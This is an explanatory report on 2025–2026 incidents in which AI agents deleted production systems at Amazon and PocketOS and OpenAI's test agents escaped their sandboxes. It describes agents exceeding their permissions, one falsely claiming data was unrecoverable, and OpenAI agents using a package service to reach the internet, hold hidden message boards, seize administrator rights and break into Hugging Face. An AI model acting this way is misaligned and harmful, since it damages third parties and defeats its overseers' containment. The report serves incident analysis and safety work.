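# Outages and international disputes attributed to AI systems with inadequate deployment controls

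## What counts as an incident, and which limits an AI system can be given

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human input between actions. Between December 2025 and November 2026, AI agents deleted live systems at companies that used them, overloaded online services and entered other organisations' computer systems, including an Australian government portal. Their operators had often left out a deployment control, which is a limit on what a running AI system may reach, change, send or publish, or a way to monitor or stop it.

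There is no agreed count of these incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (NIST is the US standards institute), an executive of the security firm Mitiga wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, while the executive's own tally was more than 80. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the problem, which is a reason for some caution about the higher figure. Any such count also depends on what qualifies as an incident, such as whether to include a test in which nothing broke or an outage at a company that merely happens to use AI.

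### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, that can run commands, open web pages or send messages. OpenAI has described how this works in Codex, its coding agent. The harness sends the user's request to the model, which outputs either a final reply or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final reply.

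ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a request to fix a bug in a program's login code. The agent might read several files, run the existing tests to see which fail, edit the code, run the tests again, correct a style error and test once more. On longer jobs, a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Someone who reads only the agent's final message sees almost none of these actions.

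The model only proposes actions, which other software carries out or refuses. An operator can therefore put limits in that software, and they hold whatever text the model produces. A written instruction such as "do not delete anything" is weaker because it is part of the text the model reads and works only if the model follows it. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warned in joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, that agents may bypass even system-level instructions in pursuit of an objective.

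Older automation is easier to predict than AI agents. In December 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguished workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and use of tools. *Before It's Too Late*, by Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, adds that the same input does not always lead an agent to the same output. An agent that behaved well in ten trials may do something else in the eleventh, which is a good reason to limit what any single action can do rather than rely on earlier trials.

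### The deployment controls

Permissions are the actions that an account or access key allows, whether a person or a program is using it. An assistant that arranges one manager's meetings needs access only to that manager's calendar, and ASD's ACSC and its partners cite a calendar bot that can read everyone's as a typical example of excessive permissions. They also describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches on a company's devices and is allowed to change files anywhere. When a user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because its account can. With a narrower account, the agent would have installed the patch but been unable to delete the logs.

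Permission in this technical sense is different from authority. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, illustrates this with a purchasing agent whose task is to compare offers. The agent's account may well be able to place an order, though nobody has authorised one. An operator who argues afterwards that an agent "had permission" could mean either, so the claim needs clarifying.

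Second-person approval requires another person to agree before anyone, or any agent, changes a live system. Consumer assistants offer a lighter version, in which the user confirms before the agent sends a message, changes a file or buys something. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* advises readers to switch this on where they can. It catches some mistakes, but the user who confirms also set the task, and may stop reading the prompts after seeing many of them. The six cyber agencies want human approval for actions where an error could have serious consequences, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions those are.

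A sandbox is an isolated computer environment that should keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. For example, a shop can let an agent rebuild its website on a copy filled with invented customers while real customers keep buying from the live site, called the production system. The protection depends on how well the two are separated, because a mistake in one can damage the other if they share a password or a database.

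Limits on internet access are often combined with a sandbox, but an operator can get one right and the other wrong. An AI travel agent, for example, might be allowed to open only three airlines' sites. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted addresses where possible, with all other traffic blocked and the permitted traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Limits on internet access are very important during an evaluation, a test of what a model can do, because evaluators often switch off some of the other safeguards.

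A rate limit is a cap on how many requests a program may send to a service in a given time. A person looking up train times makes a few requests a minute. An agent, or several hundred copies of one, can make thousands without any hostile purpose, and the railway may find this hard to tell from an attack. The agents' operator can set a cap on its own agents, or the railway can set one on its visitors. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a scenario in which such a limit would be needed. A small planning flaw leads a group of agents to keep handing unclear subtasks to one another, and the traffic grows until it strains the system.

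Monitoring means keeping a record of what the agent does and checking it soon enough to act on it, as a bank does when it texts a customer about an odd card payment. The agent must not be able to alter the record. Agents can work faster than people can read, so operators pair monitoring with an automatic stop, software that halts the agent when a set condition occurs. For example, an agent that pays invoices might halt after three payments in an hour to a supplier the company has never used. Halting one process is not always enough. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop noted that isolating a single machine may fail to contain an agent with access to several connected services, and the workshop report lists cancelling access keys among the areas that need more work.

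Recoverable backups can reduce the harm from a deletion from the loss of a business to the loss of an hour, though they do not prevent the deletion itself. For example, if an agent wipes a laptop and an online album, copies of the family photographs on a drive in a drawer survive because no account can reach them. A backup is much less useful if the agent's own account can delete it or if nobody has ever tried to restore it.

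Limits on what a model may publish cover both text and images. A shop can let an agent draft replies to customer reviews but require a member of staff to post them, and a filter can stop a chatbot from posting a sexual image of a real person. These limits matter even for a model that does nothing but publish, because a chatbot with no access to anyone's files can still post something that leads a foreign regulator to investigate its owner.

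All of these controls have drawbacks. Approval takes time, accounts with narrow permissions block tasks that nobody foresaw, and filters block harmless material. One of the six agencies' scenarios begins with an organisation giving a procurement agent broad access to reduce friction. The agencies recommend overlapping several controls, so that the failure of one does not decide the outcome, and limiting agents to low-risk tasks. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that more capable models would necessarily escape human control. The Indian Express reports that they now acknowledge companies have applied basic controls less well than they had expected. They still see little evidence that agents have persistent goals of their own, and argue for both better training of the models and stronger limits around them.

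### Uninstructed actions, misuse and software faults

From outside, a missing database or an unresponsive government website looks the same whether an AI agent acted without instructions, a person directed the agent to do harm, or a server failed for reasons unrelated to AI.

An uninstructed action is a significant action by an AI system that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. US guidance of October 2026 calls an uninstructed action a "control incident" if it breaches the limits of the task or of human oversight. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's running time. The agent might disable security updates because they require a restart, a method its operator did not choose. An event still belongs in this category if human error contributed to it, and NIST, NSA and CISA expressly include cases in which an agent exploits a weakness that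 someone introduced by mistake.

The hardest borderline cases come from evaluations. Suppose an operator tells an agent to break into a computer, meaning a dummy set up for the test, and the agent breaks into a real one. The operator asked for a break-in, but not into that computer. The event can still count as an incident because the US definition covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones, but much of the responsibility then lies with whoever connected the test to the real world.

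Misuse is different because a person or a state wants the damage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be a Chinese state-sponsored operation. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decisions. The campaign resembles several of the 2026 cases in how autonomously the AI acted, but it was espionage, in which human operators picked the targets and sought the intrusions. This report excludes it because it covers only AI systems that did what nobody had asked them to do.

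The same reasoning covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that an agent will read. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed. The Mitiga executive, writing in TechRadar, calls this a blind spot because the affected organisations need protection in either case. That is a fair complaint about the scope of the guidance, but the causes still differ, and an investigator who finds an attacker's instructions has a different culprit to look for.

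In an ordinary software fault, no AI system carried out the damaging action. For example, an expired security certificate, a bad configuration file or a full disk can take a website down. The fault is still ordinary if the company develops AI or its engineers use AI tools for other work. A fault is harder to classify when it comes from code that an AI system wrote and a person then reviewed and installed, because the AI contributed to the fault but took no action on the production system. A claim that AI contributed to a fault needs different evidence from a claim that AI carried out the damaging action.

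Official categories do not always separate incidents by cause. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan for NIST guidance that would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems in one part and might group misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions in another. Readers therefore cannot tell the cause from the phrase "AI incident" in a headline.

### How to weigh a claim that AI was the cause

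The credibility of a claim that an AI system caused an event depends largely on who makes it. A developer that admits its own agent entered someone else's computer is credible because the admission is against its interest and it has the logs. Outside investigators with access to those logs are more credible still. An unnamed employee or a security vendor may be right, but needs documents to be as credible. An angry customer's post justifies little more than further investigation.

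Tool logs and network records show what happened, whereas an agent's own explanation is only more text from the same model. Eurasia Review warns against accepting that explanation as a substitute for the records. The log of the system that the agent acted on is especially useful, because the agent does not write it. Re-running the agent provides limited evidence, since it may produce different outputs under similar conditions. If several agents shared a task, even good logs may not show which one made the error. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the US agencies' recommended practices include having people verify key facts and cross-checking with models from outside the family of the model involved. Timing alone is weak evidence, because an outage in the week after a company adopts a coding agent may have many causes.

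Operators often dispute claims that an AI system caused an incident. They may deny that the event took place, accept that it did but deny that AI had a part in it, or accept AI's part but blame the user who set the permissions. Petra Molnar, a lawyer at York University's Refugee Law Lab, told The Indian Express that companies use whichever description suits them, an autonomous system that surprised everyone when the harm is spectacular or a mere tool in careless hands when it is mundane. If she is right, neither an admission nor a denial is neutral evidence, and both need checking against the logs.

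The remaining test is what harm followed. An outage is a period in which a service is wholly or partly unavailable to its users. Unauthorised access may cause no outage, and the affected organisation may learn of it only through a notification from the AI system's developer describing what the system did. Either event can lead to a dispute between governments, as can a published image. Some events cause no known harm. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs but no resulting damage. The OECD would class an event that caused no harm but plausibly could have as a hazard rather than an incident.

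### Friction between states, and between a state and a company

Friction between two states arises when one government holds another responsible for an event or presses it to act, for example through a formal protest or the threat of sanctions. Friction between a state and a foreign company arises when a government uses its own laws or influence against a firm based abroad. The government may demand an explanation, open an investigation, impose a fine or block the service, even if the company's home government takes no part.

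If an AI agent run by a US company enters an Australian government system, Australia's dispute is initially with the company. It becomes a dispute between states if Australia holds the US government responsible for the company's conduct, or if the US government threatens retaliation on the company's behalf. International law makes it fairly hard to hold the US government responsible. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct does not normally count as its government's unless, for instance, the government directed or controlled it.

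Boulanin and colleagues describe a more direct way that agents could cause friction between states. In their hypothetical scenario, two governments deploy agents, one to attack networks and one to defend them. Each agent learns that more aggressive behaviour gets results, until the two sides are exchanging cyberattacks that neither had planned. If the agent belongs to a company instead, a dispute between states requires an official act by one government towards the other, and a minister's public anger at the company is not enough.

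## Coding agents that deleted live systems at Amazon and PocketOS

Programmers often let coding agents use accounts that can change live systems, so the agents can do serious damage without breaking into anything. Agents at Amazon and at PocketOS, a small US software company, each reportedly deleted a live system while working on a routine problem. Companies, employees and customers argued afterwards over who or what was at fault, but neither case led to a dispute between governments.

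In a well-known earlier case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered the records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Replit also began work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

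### A 13-hour interruption at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents computing power and storage to other organisations. In mid-December 2025 its Cost Explorer service, which shows customers their AWS spending, stopped working in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported on the cause on 20 February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, which summarises that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

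An environment is the servers, settings and data that a service runs on. Deleting and rebuilding a test environment is a common way to clear a fault, because nobody depends on it. When a production environment is deleted, customers lose the service until it is rebuilt.

Amazon said on its corporate website that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Computing, storage and databases kept running. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but gave no duration. The 13-hour figure comes from the Financial Times's sources, and Amazon did not dispute it in its post.

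A much bigger AWS outage two months earlier lasted 15 hours and disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

### How an agent can skip second-person approval

Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company's AI tools receive the same permissions as the engineer using them. They also said the engineers had made the changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires.

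Suppose an engineer's account can rebuild a company's billing service, but the company requires a colleague to approve first. If software enforces that rule, a command from the engineer, or from any agent using the same account, waits for approval. If the rule is only a custom, the command runs at once. It also runs at once if the company enforces the rule only on the usual route for changes and the command reaches the service directly.

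The engineer would probably still ask, knowing the custom and the damage a mistake could do. The agent gets the account's permissions without the engineer's reasons for holding back. A system that has worked well for years because careful people used it can therefore become dangerous once someone connects an agent to it, even if nobody has changed the settings.

Inherited permissions also make it harder to tell whether the engineer or the agent deleted a service. Unless the company labels agent activity separately, the log lists the deletion under the engineer's account in either case. Giving the agent its own account with narrower permissions would limit what it can delete and distinguish its actions from the engineer's.

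Amazon has not explained how the December changes went ahead without a second approval. It added "mandatory peer review for production access" afterwards, which implies that at least one way of reaching a production system had not required peer review.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. The engineer had been using a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that an account can take on. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with a person typing commands by hand.

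Amazon had already told the Financial Times much of this, and the newspaper's original story included it. The company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said there was no evidence that mistakes are more common with them. It also said that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", in the words of an AWS spokesperson quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. However, the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so Amazon considered this a problem of access, not AI autonomy.

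Amazon implicitly concedes that engineers were using an AI tool, since its post calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. The company neither confirms nor denies the most damaging detail, that Kiro chose to delete the environment. That detail comes from anonymous sources whose documents the public has not seen.

Both sides may have had reasons to slant their accounts. GeekWire observed that stories about outages caused by AI are especially unwelcome to Amazon because it sells Kiro. Some Amazon employees doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, while management wanted 80 per cent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Resentment of that target could have influenced what they told a reporter. Kiro's logs would settle most of the dispute, but Amazon has not published them.

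### Whether "user error" rules out "AI error"

If the Financial Times's account is right, both descriptions can be true, because the interruption required both the broad permissions and Kiro's decision to delete the environment. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and a more cautious repair would probably have kept Cost Explorer running even with the broad permissions.

Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done the same damage. But a colleague can review a script before it runs, whereas an agent may not produce anything to review until it has acted. A role with too many permissions is therefore riskier when an agent uses it, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than people do.

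Amazon's explanation is also incomplete, because broad permissions expand what Kiro can do but would not alone have switched off its default request for authorisation. Either the engineer approved the deletion, perhaps without reading the request closely, or someone had configured Kiro to skip the request.

"User error" fairly describes most of what happened if the engineer approved the deletion. If Kiro acted without asking for approval, the user's mistake was to leave the decision to the agent, which then made a bad one. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention, which suggests that Kiro did not ask for approval. But this is a single anonymous remark about two incidents, and it does not describe Kiro's settings.

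The answer also affects how to classify the event. If nobody had approved the deletion, it would be an uninstructed action, regardless of any problem with the role.

### What Amazon changed

Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards" after the December interruption, including mandatory peer review for production access and, according to Techzine, staff training.

"Peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague must approve an engineer's access to a live system, which would help catch a role with overly broad permissions. It could also mean that a colleague must approve each change, which would give someone a chance to stop a deletion. Only approval of each change is second-person approval in the sense used here. Training is the weaker measure because it depends on engineers remembering it when they are in a hurry.

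Amazon wrote that the event had no big impact and that it made these changes because it insists on learning from its operations. That may well be true, but Amazon would have had little reason to make peer review mandatory if it considered the lack of a second approval irrelevant.

### The disputed second incident

The senior AWS employee spoke of at least two production outages in recent months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Three employees linked the earlier one to Amazon Q Developer, an AI chatbot that helps engineers write code. The published accounts do not say which system failed, for how long, or what Q Developer did. The timing is also uncertain, because a Reuters report carried by The Standard puts both outages in December, while GeekWire places them only within recent months.

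Amazon accepts that a second incident happened but denies that it affected AWS. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, the company told the Financial Times that the second incident had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service" and that user error caused both incidents. In its later post, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

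Both sides acknowledge a second incident, so it is fairly well established that one occurred. The claim that Q Developer caused it is much weaker, because it rests on the word of three unnamed employees, with no published document and no description of what the tool did.

A similar argument broke out in March 2026 over Amazon's retail website, which had four high-severity incidents in a week. In one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Fortune (2026) reports that both CNBC and the Financial Times had seen internal documents. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote to staff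 that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

In another published correction, Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, that none had involved AI-written code and that AWS had no part in them. It said that in the one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, took the two corrections as a sign that Amazon's communications had moved from "informing" to "coping".

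Amazon has a stronger case here than it did in December. If its description is accurate, a person acted on the AI tool's advice, and the tool did not act on a production system without instructions. But Amazon also described the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own statement that the bad advice came from an AI tool. The deleted reference does not resolve this, because an editor may have removed it for being either wrong or embarrassing.

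### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X on 25 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from the US company Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

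Crane writes that on the afternoon of Friday 24 April, Cursor was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its systems, when it came across login credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

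Cursor could do this because it had found an access key in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services and did not know that it could also delete storage. Although the staging environment was separate from the production system, it was a poor sandbox because an agent working in it could read a key that gave access to both.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have created a safer key. Crane says Railway's keys cannot be limited to particular operations, environments or resources, so each one gives complete control. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already limit a key to one project or even one environment. PocketOS's key covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice clear and that the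 easiest way to create a key gave it too much access.

Abdelwahab's reply answers only part of the complaint. A key restricted to the staging environment could not have deleted the production database. But if Crane needed the key to manage web addresses for live services, it had to work in production, and restricting it by environment might not have helped. He would have needed a key that could only change web addresses. The finer permissions Abdelwahab describes are for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

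The deletion also required no confirmation. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but Cursor sent the request through the API, the interface for software, where deletions took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts relied on the API to carry out whatever they requested. This is reasonable for a script whose author has chosen every step, but an agent can use the same API to do something that no person decided on.

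Cursor might also have asked for approval first. Crane points out that its documentation advertises guardrails against destructive commands and that its published advice recommends human approval for sensitive operations. He does not say whether he had set Cursor to run commands without asking, which would affect how much its maker is to blame.

Crane had relied partly on written rules. The rule the agent later quoted prohibited destructive "git" commands unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule as worded did not cover deleting a storage volume. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the real limits belong in the key and the hosting company's software.

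Crane writes that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and Railway warned in its documentation that wiping the volume would delete them. The most recent copy he could restore was three months old. Railway also kept off-site backups for disasters such as a data-centre failure. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion command made the backups look unavailable to the customer, though the data still existed. Crane could not use the data until someone at Railway restored it.

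### The 30 hours and the recovery

Crane does not say in his post how long PocketOS was completely unavailable. He writes that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored the three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. Some reports nevertheless give the impression that PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours.

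On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system continued to bill them.

Railway recovered the data over the weekend. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that the recovery took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. The data came back "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Because only Railway could restore the backup, much of the delay seems to have come from reaching someone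 there who could do it.

Railway then changed the programming interface so that deletions made through it also take effect after 48 hours, and it applied the same delay to the backups. It promised to make clearer what each key can access. An agent could still send the same command, but the customer would have two days to notice and cancel it.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's dedicated connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived keys and a fixed set of actions. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent using it cannot "go rogue" is too strong, because a fixed set of actions limits the damage but an agent can still use a permitted action at the wrong moment.

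### How far the evidence supports Crane

Crane is the only source for several parts of the story, including the task he had given Cursor, the mismatched credentials, the nine-second timing, the purpose of the key and most of the harm to his customers. He had a motive to blame his suppliers, and he wrote in evident anger. He quotes Cooper's public reply to him but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

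Crane also emphasizes what he calls the agent's confession, a message listing the rules it had broken. Futurism cautions that his account is not wholly reliable because it relies so heavily on this message, which the model produced only when Crane asked why it had deleted the data. His post includes the deletion command and the message, but not a full log of the Cursor session.

Railway's account supports the central facts. Abdelwahab confirms that a request with a valid, account-wide key deleted a production volume immediately. He also accepts that an agent sent the request and that nobody had told it to delete a database. His agreement here is weaker evidence, because a request with a valid key looks much the same whether a person or an agent sends it, and Railway may have taken Crane's word. Still, Railway could have gained from disputing Crane's version and did not, and Crane had little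 to gain from announcing that he had lost his customers' data. The evidence that an agent deleted the data is therefore stronger than the evidence of an agent's role in the Kiro case, where the key detail comes from anonymous sources.

ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it reported the recovery. Without Cursor's account, outsiders cannot tell whether its advertised guardrails failed, whether they did not cover this kind of command, or whether PocketOS had turned them off.

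Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and Railway's design most of all. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* mentions that some social media users blamed Crane. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned key, which puts most of the responsibility on the customer, much as Amazon put it on the engineer. He acknowledged in the same statement that the interface had lacked the delay Railway used elsewhere. Crane said of the risks, "I thought we were protected," and told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day.

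## The OpenAI agents that crashed an internal service and broke into Hugging Face

The agents at Amazon and PocketOS deleted systems that their accounts already had permission to change. OpenAI's agents started with much less access, because the company was testing them in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. In early July 2026, they overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services until it failed. A week later, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

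The main accounts are OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) and the technical report released with it. On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour. The evidence that AI agents caused both events is very strong. OpenAI admitted it against its own interest, outside researchers read the agents' logs, and Hugging Face found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own records. The evidence about why OpenAI reacted so late is weaker because almost all of it comes from OpenAI.

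### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, which evaluates whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The agents' instructions therefore called for break-ins, but only into programs set aside for the test.

OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It turns off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products so that it can measure the most a model can do. This is reasonable, because OpenAI would learn little about a model's abilities if the model refused every task.

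The sandboxes shared one outside connection. Agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them download packages from Artifactory, a JFrog service that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Artifactory could reach the internet, though the agents could not, and many agents used the same login for it.

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, and was trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the METR and Redwood report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on this model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

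### Warning signs in May and June

The problems began during training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent that lacked a file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes the next day and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were now communicating through the package service.

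By 26 May, agents had used the package service to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team in its blog post or describe what the team did next.

A month later, on 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym tasks gained administrator rights over the package service. A security tool raised an alert the following day, and the responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI describes the alert in the technical report without giving a reason for this advice, and omits the alert from the timeline in its blog post.

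### The July outage and the repair

The agents kept sending large numbers of requests to the package service, which became unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. This time the responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with other changes to the service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the weak points it knew of and restricted the requests that agents could make. It told JFrog about the weakness on 6 July.

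OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another weakness in the package service, used it to get back on the internet, and built a new message board.

A rate limit on each agent might have prevented the outage, but the agents would still have had their administrator rights. Without the outage, OpenAI might have discovered those rights even later.

### Why OpenAI missed what the outage meant

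OpenAI treated the outage as a broken service that also had a security hole. By that standard its staff did well, since within a few days they found the unauthorised account, closed the hole and informed the vendor. The same work might have been enough to keep out a human intruder from outside.

The activity came from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had closed one route to the internet before restarting the tests, but the agents again faced tasks that no model had ever solved, still without the monitoring that the company used elsewhere. Agents that got stuck had the same reasons as before to look for a way out.

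OpenAI notes that the research model had gone through training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. Rebuilding the package service erased the agents' notes, but not anything the model had learned during that time. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on.

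OpenAI's main explanation is that information did not reach the people who needed it. A team had seen the message board and the internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or understand what communication between the agents meant. They saw a compromised service but not a wider failure of containment, because they did not know that agents had been leaving the sandbox and helping one another for weeks.

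This is plausible but incomplete. On 27 June, eight days before the July response began, the responders to a security alert had already described the package service as an improvised message board. The information had therefore reached the people whose job was to handle such alerts. In its account of those days, OpenAI does not explain why it did not reach the leaders a week later.

The type of event may also have mattered. An outage in a shared service naturally goes to the engineers who run and protect it, whose task is to restore it safely. Alignment specialists study whether a model is pursuing something its developers did not intend. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can approve restarting a run, which suggests that the old rules did not settle these questions.

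An agent probing a network during a hacking test is not obviously alarming, and the advice of 27 June may have seemed sensible that day. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents in a test had taken administrator control of a service outside their tasks.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post it writes that they "should have". The blog post's wording fits the facts better, because OpenAI's staff investigated one of those signals and decided to let the tests continue.

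After an AI agent causes an outage, operators need to repair the service, find out what the agent was trying to do, and keep similar agents switched off until they have dealt with the cause of its behavior.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

After the repair, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task set up what became the main message board. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined within a few hours and exchanged over a thousand messages. Agents assigned work to one another, and one assigned hundreds of jobs.

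On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next day agents used these and previously unknown weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to start running their own commands on its production servers. In less than 13 hours they went from having access to one part of a server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. The last significant attack came on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

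Many of the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped because of the harm to real infrastructure, then resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 per cent soon joined it.

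### How OpenAI discovered its own part

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of research servers, and a security alert about unusual activity prompted OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this discovery his favourite detail of the affair.

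OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This gives OpenAI a little too much credit, because its alert of 19 July concerned its own network and came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI did acknowledge in the same statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

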